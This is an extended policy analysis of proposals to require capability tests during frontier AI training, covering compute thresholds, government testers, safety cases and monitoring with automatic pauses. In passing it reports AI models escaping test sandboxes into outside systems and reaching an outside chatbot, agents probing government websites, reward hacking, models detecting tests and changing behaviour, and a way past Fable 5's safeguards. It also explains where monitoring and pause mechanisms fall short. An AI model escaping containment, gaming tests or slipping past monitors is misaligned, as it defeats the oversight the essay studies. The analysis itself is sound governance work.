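| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |

### How the laws count computation

All three laws use training computation to decide which models they cover, because a developer can estimate it before a run and no one has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. Pretraining a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 8 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after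 about 83 trillion.

The gap between the two thresholds is large in practice. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the size Meta used for Llama 3, would pass the EU's threshold after about 18 days and California's after about 177 if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A 54-day run would use roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

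The laws also differ in which computation they count toward their thresholds. The EU counts everything meant to improve the model before deployment, and the Act's recitals mention pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company can't stay under the threshold by treating later training as a separate project. But SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so a model trained heavily on the output of other models could have a higher total under the EU's rules than under California's. New York's original bill combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million. According to MultiState, the final version covers the same models as California's law.

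Many of the models the American threshold was written to cover may already fall below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

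If Kaplan counts training computation the way California does, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them or give the state summaries of the risks from using them internally, though it could keep publishing reports on them voluntarily. It would still be a frontier developer, and still need a framework, as long as it had trained or started to train at least one model above the computation threshold. However, much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating rollouts, and a count that left this out could be well below the legal total.

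The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations has held up better. The Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and a provider above it can argue that its model poses none. But any fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and with fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, and Kaplan's statement is a strong reason to recommend an update.

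### The Seoul commitments and the government testers

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments cover testing during training more plainly than any other official text, but they have no legal force. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The commitments set no dates for tests during training and do not appoint anyone to check them. Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its own promise to pause suggest that companies may not keep the second, stronger promise when competition increases.

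Governments have their own testers, but these depend largely on the companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It also publishes guidance, which developers can ignore without penalty. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that in October 2026 the institute addressed gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

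The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. Under an earlier name, it reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November 24, asks for public comment on a CAISSI draft about measuring uplift, or how much a model's help improves what people can do. The centre's independence is in some doubt, since PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had begun receiving informal reports from its staff. This matters for any plan to have a government body judge test results, because the White House has taken a firm position on slowing AI down.

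### Washington in 2026

The main federal document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyberattack and defence capabilities. Unlike a compute threshold, this test can cover a small but capable model. But it leaves out biological weapons and misalignment, and outsiders cannot see the cutoff.

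The order applies to unfinished models in one respect. A developer may ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered, so agencies could in principle examine a checkpoint, but the developer decides whether and when to ask. The 30-day window would usually open late in development. For Mythos Preview, which went to partner organisations on April 7, it would have opened on March 8, 12 days after Anthropic began using the model widely in-house.

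Under Section 3(c), the order authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, argues that the president could not have imposed one without authority from Congress. The framework is hard to assess because the White House has kept it from the public since completing it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). One person quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called it "a pre-release cooperation mechanism".

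The government can also act without a developer's cooperation. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for everyone, days after their launch. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the company traced the government's concern to Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The administration had lifted the restrictions by June 30. Fable 5 returned to general use, and Mythos 5 went back to a group of government-approved US organisations. Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the administration's request.

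After that episode, it is hard to call the arrangement fully voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system, and companies that saw a rival lose its newest products for over two weeks have good reason to cooperate. But the pressure applies to access and release. Commerce acted against finished models because of a flaw in a safeguard, and a test during training might not have found that flaw, since developers add some safeguards at the end of training or outside the model.

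The Trump administration openly opposes slowing AI development. In September, two days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called on the industry to slow down, Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). The main reason for this opposition is competition with China. Trump and his allies also regard the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

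Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Fox News that companies that believe their technology is unsafe can stop without anyone forcing them. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 carried his remarks in *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). He is right that they can stop. Within a week, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second such pause in three months. But Kratsios's argument does not address the collective action problem that Anthropic cites. Only a rule that binds every developer would do that, and Garekar describes Congress as too divided to pass one, with major legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

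## The case for required tests on a fixed schedule

The argument for required tests at set points in a training run has four premises, and different evidence bears on each. First, dangerous abilities or tendencies can appear partway through a run. Second, some can do harm before release. Third, developers have weak incentives to look for them, or to stop if they find any. Fourth, a test scheduled in advance is harder to evade than one left to managers' judgement under pressure.

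| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities or tendencies can appear mid-run | What tests of unfinished models can detect | Tests before and after the run would be enough |
| Some harm is possible before release | Escapes from test environments, theft of weights, damage during internal use | Most tests could wait for the finished model |
| Developers have weak incentives to look or to stop | Whether findings during training have changed decisions | Voluntary testing would be enough |
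| A fixed date is harder to evade | Companies' record with schedules, and what frequent tests cost them | A rule could leave the timing to the developer |

### Support for the premises

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that nobody can reliably predict which models will have dangerous abilities, and that such abilities can go unnoticed once they appear. If that is right, the wait until the next test matters. Suppose a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear on any day of a 60-day run and every test would catch it. With one test at the end, the developer goes 30 days on average without knowing. With n evenly spaced tests, including one at the end, the average wait is 30/n days. A second test shortens the average wait by 15 days, but a sixth shortens it by only one, so this reasoning supports a handful of tests rather than dozens.

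Delaying tests is risky if a model can do harm in the meantime. Anderljung and colleagues worried that a dangerous ability might spread beyond the developer or grow stronger with further training. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case of harm before release, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models was a research prototype not intended for public release.

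Developers have good commercial reasons to find some problems during training, such as reward hacking that limits a model's abilities. But Apollo Research sees little product incentive for them to search for hidden aims in a model that behaves well in use. It also has the impression that alignment work during model development is already very rushed.

Stopping a training run is harder than testing the model, because of the collective action problem that Anthropic cites. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees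 about the race but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Both points favour a rule imposed from outside, since even a sincere chief executive has a large financial stake in the decision.

The premise about fixed dates gets the least attention, although it is the only one that specifically supports a schedule. An outsider can check whether a test took place on day 20 much more easily than whether a manager honestly believed that no test was necessary. Anthropic's three-day delay under its first policy was minor, but anyone could see that it was a breach, whereas a promise to test "as appropriate" is very hard to breach.

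Tests can have fixed dates and still be timed to suit each training run. The Frontier Model Forum, on the other side of the debate, sensibly suggests that the timing should depend on the type of risk, the planned increase in model size and how easily the developer could reverse a deployment. A developer could take all of these into account when drawing up a run's schedule and then be bound by it.

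Commitments made in advance do not have to follow a fixed schedule either. After the July breach, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams to worrying activity within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the model's work if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Like a test date, the automatic pause means that people under pressure do not have to decide whether to act, but it only works for behaviour that the monitoring detects.

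### From a suggestion to a licence

The idea began as a cautious suggestion by Shevlane and colleagues, who wrote that researchers "could" run tests for extreme risks at regular intervals during training. Their recommendations to policymakers covered outside audits and the regulation of deployment, but not a legal duty to test at those intervals. They also advised developers to prepare for a pause by having other projects ready to use the idle chips and by avoiding firm promises to customers or investors about release dates. A company that followed this advice would lose much less money if a bad test result on day 40 led it to pause training.

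Anderljung and colleagues went a little further, saying developers should test for dangerous capabilities during training as well as immediately after it. They added in a footnote that it "may be sensible to require" assessments partway through. Seven people contributed to both papers, so this was more the same group developing its view than a second independent endorsement.

They also considered licences for development itself and found precedents in the United States. Experimental aircraft there need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. But they warned that rules on development could burden safety research, favour established companies and become outdated quickly.

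In August 2023, Hillebrandt proposed in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* that automatic tests come closer together as a run proceeds. Training would stop automatically if the tests showed a sudden jump in capability, or if early results suggested that the model would far exceed existing ones. If each gap were half the previous one, tests in a 60-day run would fall on about days 30, 45, 53 and 56. A month later, Anthropic adopted a rule that triggers tests after each fourfold increase in compute, which would put them on days 2, 10 and 38. Hillebrandt's timing suits post-training much better, but it leaves the first half of the run untested.

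### How a training licence would work

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most complete version of the idea, adapted from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. A company would need this agency's permission before training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A company first reports how much computation it plans to use. If this exceeds the threshold, the agency will usually appoint a board of independent machine learning experts, its own senior officials and any consultants the board requests. The company then applies for a Training Authorization, in effect a licence for one run. In its application, the company describes the model, the training data, the computation planned for each stage, the safety measures and the security of the data centres.

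The application must also predict how well the model will perform at various checkpoints, with a tolerance range for each prediction. The company can base the predictions on earlier models and on scaling laws, the regular relationships between training computation and performance. The board examines the reasoning, and the agency is unlikely to grant the licence if the board cannot verify it.

Once training begins, the company has to run rigorous evaluations at the checkpoints and compare the results with its predictions. Suppose it predicted a score of 40–50% on a hacking test a third of the way through, and the model scores 65%. The company must then revise its forecasts for the rest of the run and persuade the agency that training is still safe. It does not have to explain why the model did better than expected, because the reason may be unknown. If the new forecast for the end of training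 is well above the old one, the company has to strengthen its safety and security measures.

In extreme cases the board can halt the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is likely to improve substantially. The board can also order a pause if the company would probably not have received its licence under the new forecast. While training continues, the agency and the company draw up the requirements for release, which needs a separate approval.

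The scheme's predictions give a company a financial reason to understand its own training run, which it lacks under the premise about weak incentives. If it overestimates its model's abilities, it has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and if it underestimates them, it risks a pause. The predictions also let a regulator act on an unexpected ability without having to decide beforehand which abilities to expect.

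Other parts of *Certified Safe* are out of date. It assumed that pretraining would use the vast majority of the computation and that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would capture the largest future models. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, so they would not have needed a licence. The paper also acknowledges that a company could falsify results or secretly use an unapproved model internally. It allows that a first version of the system might require approval only before sale and add the training licence later, when theft becomes a greater concern.

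In June 2026 Amodei endorsed part of this scheme in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for regulation modelled on the FAA, with mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release it judged unacceptably risky. However, his proposal applies at release, not at checkpoints during training. The aviation comparison does not require waiting until release, since the FAA issues special certificates for experimental aircraft. Amodei also expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and governments control nuclear materials before they are offered for sale.

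### Outside assessment of the whole run

In its training-run assessment, Apollo puts less weight on dates than on who examines the model and how much they can see. The most accessible tier consists of checkpoint tests, which either the developer or the evaluator can run. Apollo wants these tests to focus on tendencies such as seeking power or behaving well only to get through training.

A second tier allows inspection of the training data. A checkpoint test can show that a model games its training in an artificial scenario, but not that it did so in its real training tasks and was rewarded for it, which would be much more alarming. The data can also help trace a bad habit to its source. A faulty set of example answers is fairly easy to replace, but slight pressure toward the habit across hundreds of RL tasks is harder to fix. Apollo worries that developers will be too quick to conclude that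 they have the easier problem.

Apollo suggests limiting what outsiders see by starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Alternatively, the evaluator could send instructions for an automated search of the data and receive only the scores.

The final tier is a review of the developer's decisions, based on a log of the problems it saw and the repairs it made. Reviewers need the log because a series of reasonable repairs can hide a problem. Suppose each repair has a one-in-five chance of removing the warning sign without removing its cause. After five repairs, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The finished model would look fine, and reviewers would have no reason to doubt it without the record of repairs.

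Apollo gives three reasons for using outsiders. Developers lack the incentive to look hard for hidden aims. Even a thorough developer cannot prove its conclusions to the public without disclosing secrets, whereas an independent reviewer could see the evidence and publish only the verdict. A specialist organisation could also learn from several companies' training runs. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it intends to carry out such assessments itself, but its point about credibility would apply to any independent reviewer.

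It also acknowledges that the methods are immature. Nobody has yet seen a model develop sustained, concealed aims in ordinary training, so it is unclear how to test for them "even with perfect access". Nobody knows how much repair is too much, either. Outsiders need access to develop the methods, but developers are reluctant to give it until the methods exist.

Apollo therefore recommends that developers try checkpoint tests immediately and build up to the rest through joint research. It accepts that regulation could make the assessments mandatory but doesn't expect this to happen in time. It would not tie them to the release schedule in the early stages. Its proposal is a stronger argument for requiring access to a training run than for requiring tests on fixed dates. There has been some progress on access. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent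 access to the company* that outside evaluators would have permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices.

### What the calls for pacing ask for

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, does not support mandatory tests, though it is easily misread that way. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It soon had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

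*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the full text of the employees' letter. The letter's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It contains no request to slow down now and no mention of checkpoints or a testing schedule.

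Some supporters want more than the letter requests. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for greater openness about frontier training and internal deployment. Mowshowitz would require better tests and make a company pause frontier training until it could pass them, which is close to a mandate but sets no dates.

The letter is better evidence for the premise about incentives. It states that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. More than a thousand employees say this about their own industry, and two of the companies agree, so it is hard to argue that developers can be relied on to stop whenever they should.

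Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, comes closer to arguing for a schedule. In response to the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced after their models broke into outside systems, he called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He also wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

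A schedule of tests could be predictable and verifiable, but it would not by itself control the pace of development. If every model passed, or if failing had no consequences, development would continue at the same speed. Governments could also control the pace without testing checkpoints, for example by limiting the computation in each training run. Adler's objection to ad hoc decisions does support the premise about fixed dates, because both companies paused only after something had gone wrong.

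### Weak tests on the right dates

A developer could meet every deadline with tests too weak to find anything. This has partly happened already, since some of the tests Anthropic ran under its first schedule lacked basic elicitation. The EU's code of practice is especially vulnerable to this problem because it requires tests at trigger points but exempts them from its elicitation standards.

Weak tests may be worse than none if people trust the results. Anderljung and colleagues warned that shallow audits can give false assurance, and *Certified Safe* similarly warns about narrow requirements that leave out important risks. Shevlane and colleagues likened training a model to pass its safety tests to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars were built to meet emissions limits during tests but exceeded them on the road.

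Testing more often can make up for some kinds of weakness in the tests. If tests come every T days and each has a probability p of catching a dangerous ability, the average wait before detection is T(1/p − ½) days, ignoring the chance that training ends first. A perfect test every 30 days gives an average wait of 15 days, and so does a test every 10 days that catches the ability half the time. But this assumes that each test's chance of success is independent of earlier results. If testers miss an ability because they never give the model the right tools, every test will miss it.

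Supporters of a mandate therefore have to regulate the quality of tests as well as their timing. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private so that developers cannot train on them. *Certified Safe* describes running cheap tests very often and the full set less often, which would ease the conflict between frequent and thorough testing that Anthropic complained about. Its tolerance ranges would also help, because a company would have to revise its forecasts if a score fell below the range as well as above it, and a weak test would tend to produce a low score. A company could avoid this by basing its forecasts on the same weak test, but a regulator could catch that by trying the test on an older model whose abilities are well known.

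These answers work only if someone outside the training team can choose some of the tests and question the results. Without that, a schedule still leaves a dated record, so if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability that the tests missed, investigators can see what the developer tried and when. This is useful after an accident, but it is much weaker protection than supporters want from a mandate.

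## The case for a safety argument before each training stage, and the case for testing only before use

Two alternatives to a fixed testing schedule rely less on dates. The first requires the developer to argue in writing, with evidence, that a stage of training is acceptably safe before starting or continuing it, and to monitor the model in between. The second requires no tests during training, but the developer must test the model before anyone inside or outside the company uses it.

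### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. It splits a broad claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company", into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, a method borrowed from safety-critical industries, as arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued more broadly that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

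Members of the public can ask a released model for almost anything, so the case for release has to be largely about the model and its safeguards. During training, by contrast, the model works in a sandbox, and the developer can argue that even a dangerous model is safe to train because it cannot reach anything it might damage. That argument requires less knowledge of the model, but still some, because the sandbox has to hold against the model as it will be at the end of the stage, which may be much more capable than the one staff had when they wrote the case. The developer therefore needs either a reliable forecast or tests of checkpoints during the stage. Someone who favours safety cases may also want checkpoint tests, and disagree with supporters of a schedule mainly about who chooses the dates.

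### OpenAI's guidelines

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from a developer, OpenAI. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In August, the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

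OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. For now it wants documentation that moves towards them. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's account for a Chinese financial news site, sets out the guidelines in three parts.

The technical part should include evidence about the model's training, containment and monitoring. For training, OpenAI wants people and automated tools to review the data, and staff to improve the graders that score the model's attempts. AI agents search the RL tasks for faults that would allow reward hacking, and fix them. Staff also track "metagaming", in which a model detects a test and changes its behaviour in response.

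Containment means several layers of security around the sandbox and the research systems that host it. Red teams keep testing these defenses for gaps by attacking them. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do in RL training, evaluations and internal deployment, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

The monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, though this usually produces more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline, the training run pauses automatically.

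The operational part governs the decision to train. Once the safety case is ready, another staff member looks for holes in it and independently assesses the risk in a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI includes safety in performance reviews.

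Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check its claims. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

The last part covers investigations of serious misalignment incidents. Researchers look for the root cause by experimenting on the training process. In an ablation, they remove one ingredient, such as a group of tasks, and see whether the behaviour still develops. In resampling, they have the model repeat part of its work many times to see how often it does the same thing. Staff receive regular updates and can apply to see the original records. OpenAI tells affected outsiders as soon as possible, and at the end it publishes the findings and the changes it has made to its operations.

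These rules require a decision when a new run begins, an alert goes unanswered or a weakness is discovered, rather than on set dates. A run without such events could continue for a long time on the basis of one document. Nothing in this account obliges OpenAI to test checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, although a good safety case would probably cite such tests. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

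### A safety case with a missing step

An incident eight days before the guidelines appeared shows how a safety case can go wrong. A research model escaped a training sandbox meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) compares OpenAI's report on the incident with the safety case for the run. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The safety case also depended on someone or something stopping the run after an alert.

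| Claim the argument needs | Evidence a reviewer could ask for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Results from red teams attacking the sandbox | The model reached an outside service |
| Monitoring notices if it does | The monitor's success rate on known escapes | An alert came within 15 minutes, but the monitor had underrated other attempts |
| The run stops after an alert | Timed drills | The run continued for about two and a half hours |

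OpenAI's public summary of the case did not cover stopping the run, though the full internal version may have. The omission could matter. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of escaping during a run and the monitor catches 90% of escapes. If every alert stops the run promptly, the chance of an uncontrolled escape is 0.5%. If only half of them do, the chance is 0.05 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or 2.75%, more than five times as high. Further tests of the sandbox and the monitor would not reveal how often alerts stop the run promptly.

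The new guidelines might not have stopped this run either. Their automatic pause applies when nobody acknowledges an alert in time, but on September 20 a person started reviewing the alert three minutes after it came. OpenAI would have needed a separate rule that the run stays paused until someone finishes the review. One argument for having a dissent report is that a good one might have pointed this out.

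### Who would judge the safety case

Under the guidelines, all three people with a veto work for OpenAI, and two of them lead its research. They read the same document, rely on the same colleagues and face the same competitors, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal gap, the chance that all three missed it would be 12.5%, but with shared mistakes it is probably higher.

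Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about the company's security months before its models broke into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. A formal dissent report would at least have required a response to the substance of their warning.

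Such a report is only useful if its author feels free to disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their dismissal from OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns as they used to. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety case programme. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, but they also argue more broadly that safety staff need to collaborate closely with outside experts to work out how to deal with the risks they find.

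OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, can require safety measures up to halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had used its authority to delay releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's corporate structure. This shows that a body inside the organisation can sometimes overrule the schedule. Delaying a release is easier than interrupting training, however, because someone has to approve a release on a particular day, whereas a training run continues until someone intervenes.

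In August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The following Tuesday, OpenAI paused some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, who expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally". The companies had different models and safeguards, so both decisions could have been right, but no independent judge could tell whether they were.

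Zinner asks whether outside auditors will see the evidence before a company decides to restart after a failure. Even Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who considers containment a matter of engineering, welcomes third-party auditors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national regulation with independent assessment. He also wants the law to require developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that they have effective safeguards, which comes close to a legal duty to produce a safety case.

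The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation relies on private assessors who would have to start from scratch. The institute suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also argues that the other duties have little force unless companies are liable for severe harm. Liability would give a company a reason to write an honest safety case even if no outsider could reject it, though the penalty would come after the damage.

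Unless an outsider can reject a poor safety argument, the approach depends on the developer's own judgement. An auditor who has access but not this power can only report a missing step in the argument, and the company can continue training.

### Capability limits that companies agree on

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that would apply to every frontier developer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. A company would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

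Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to begin because a safety case that relies on monitoring no longer holds once a model can act in ways the monitors can't follow, however low its risk seemed before.

Under this proposal, a safety argument is due when the model reaches a certain level of ability, not when a training stage begins. A model can reach that level in the middle of a run, so the developer would have to measure it during training or forecast with confidence that it would stay below that level. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure, which testers can take from any checkpoint. So even an agreement that doesn't mention checkpoint evaluation would need some form of it.

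Shared limits deal with the collective action problem better than one company's safety case can. OpenAI says its September pause in training and testing came "at a real competitive cost", and a rival that kept going presumably benefited. However, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposal would be much stronger if they specified who would check, because a company under commercial pressure could otherwise certify its own safeguards and continue.

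Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also distinguishes pacing from fixed delays. Axios reports that she thinks companies need to take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether by choice or because they have to. A safety bar without a date works whether a training run needs six extra weeks or none. But it also gives a company that wants to hurry a reason to argue that the bar requires less than it seems to.

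### Testing the model that people will use

The view that tests belong before use is more often built into rules than stated as a principle. The US executive order of June 2026, Amodei's proposal for regulation modelled on aviation and the one firm deadline in Google's framework all apply to release. OpenAI supports part of this approach. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to carry out "pre-deployment evaluations", and Lehane says the company's Astra model had to pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment.

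Not all those associated with testing only before use oppose testing during training. Google makes a loose promise about checkpoints, and OpenAI wants continuous monitoring. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically place tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. The strict position, that the law should require nothing until someone is about to use the model, is a better description of how several rules work than of what the people behind them believe.

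There is still a good argument for testing only before use. Nobody will use most checkpoints, and later training changes them, often to remove the flaws that a test would find. If the developer can show that the model people use lacks a flaw, it does not matter that an earlier version had it. Tests of the finished model also directly assess the model people will use, while testing a checkpoint requires a further inference about what the remaining training will do.

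The case of Mythos Preview partly supports this argument. Its early versions were reckless, and further training then changed the model, so a regulator who judged the finished model by those versions would have relied on outdated evidence. But Anthropic's staff were already using the early versions, so a rule that covered only public release would have missed the reckless behaviour while those versions were in use.

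A rule that requires tests only before use may still require many tests during training if "use" includes internal use. Suppose a company keeps training a model for six weeks after staff start using it and gives them an updated version each week. A strict rule would count each version as a new model and require six tests. Anthropic's old rule, which required a test at every fourfold increase in compute, would have required three over a hundredfold increase. If only the first version had to be tested, staff would use five untested versions. A sensible rule would probably exempt small updates, but someone would have to decide which updates count as small.

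### Forecasts and safety buffers

A developer that does not test during a run needs another reason to believe the run is not producing a dangerous model. It can get one by studying earlier and smaller models, as Shevlane and colleagues advise. If those models improved steadily with added compute, the developer can extend the trend to the planned run and leave a safety buffer in case the forecast is wrong.

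With a sixfold buffer like Anthropic's old one, a developer could train a model with 2.5 times the effective compute of the last tested model without testing it during training. A second increase of the same size would bring the total to 6.25 times, which is outside the buffer. The developer therefore has to test the first new model before relying on the buffer for the second, and testing it before release is enough.

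The buffer also has to be large compared with the error in the forecast. A company might expect its finished model to score 60 on a test where 80 marks the danger level. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model has about a 2% chance of reaching 80. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance is about 16%. The company would need a good record of past forecasts to know which figure applies, and a new training method might make that record a poor guide.

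Buffers also give less warning time when progress speeds up. The time horizons METR measures now double about twice as fast as it estimated in March 2025, so a company that set its buffer then and never revised it would have about half the warning time it expected.

Forecasts work best when progress is smooth, which is also when a developer least needs extra tests. In 2024, Anthropic could not confidently predict its own buffer, and Mythos Preview later seemed to jump in ability. Testing only before use is therefore easier to justify for a modest update to a familiar model than for a large training run with new methods. A developer could reduce the risk by tracking a few easy-to-measure indicators during the run, but it would then no longer be testing only before use.

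### Limited regulators and outdated tests

Government testers have limited capacity, which is a practical reason to save their effort for models that people will use. Suppose a thorough assessment, like the British institute's, takes a team five weeks, and five companies each put four models into use a year. The assessments would take 100 team-weeks a year, or about two full-time teams. Adding three assessments during each training run would raise the total to 400 team-weeks, or about eight teams.

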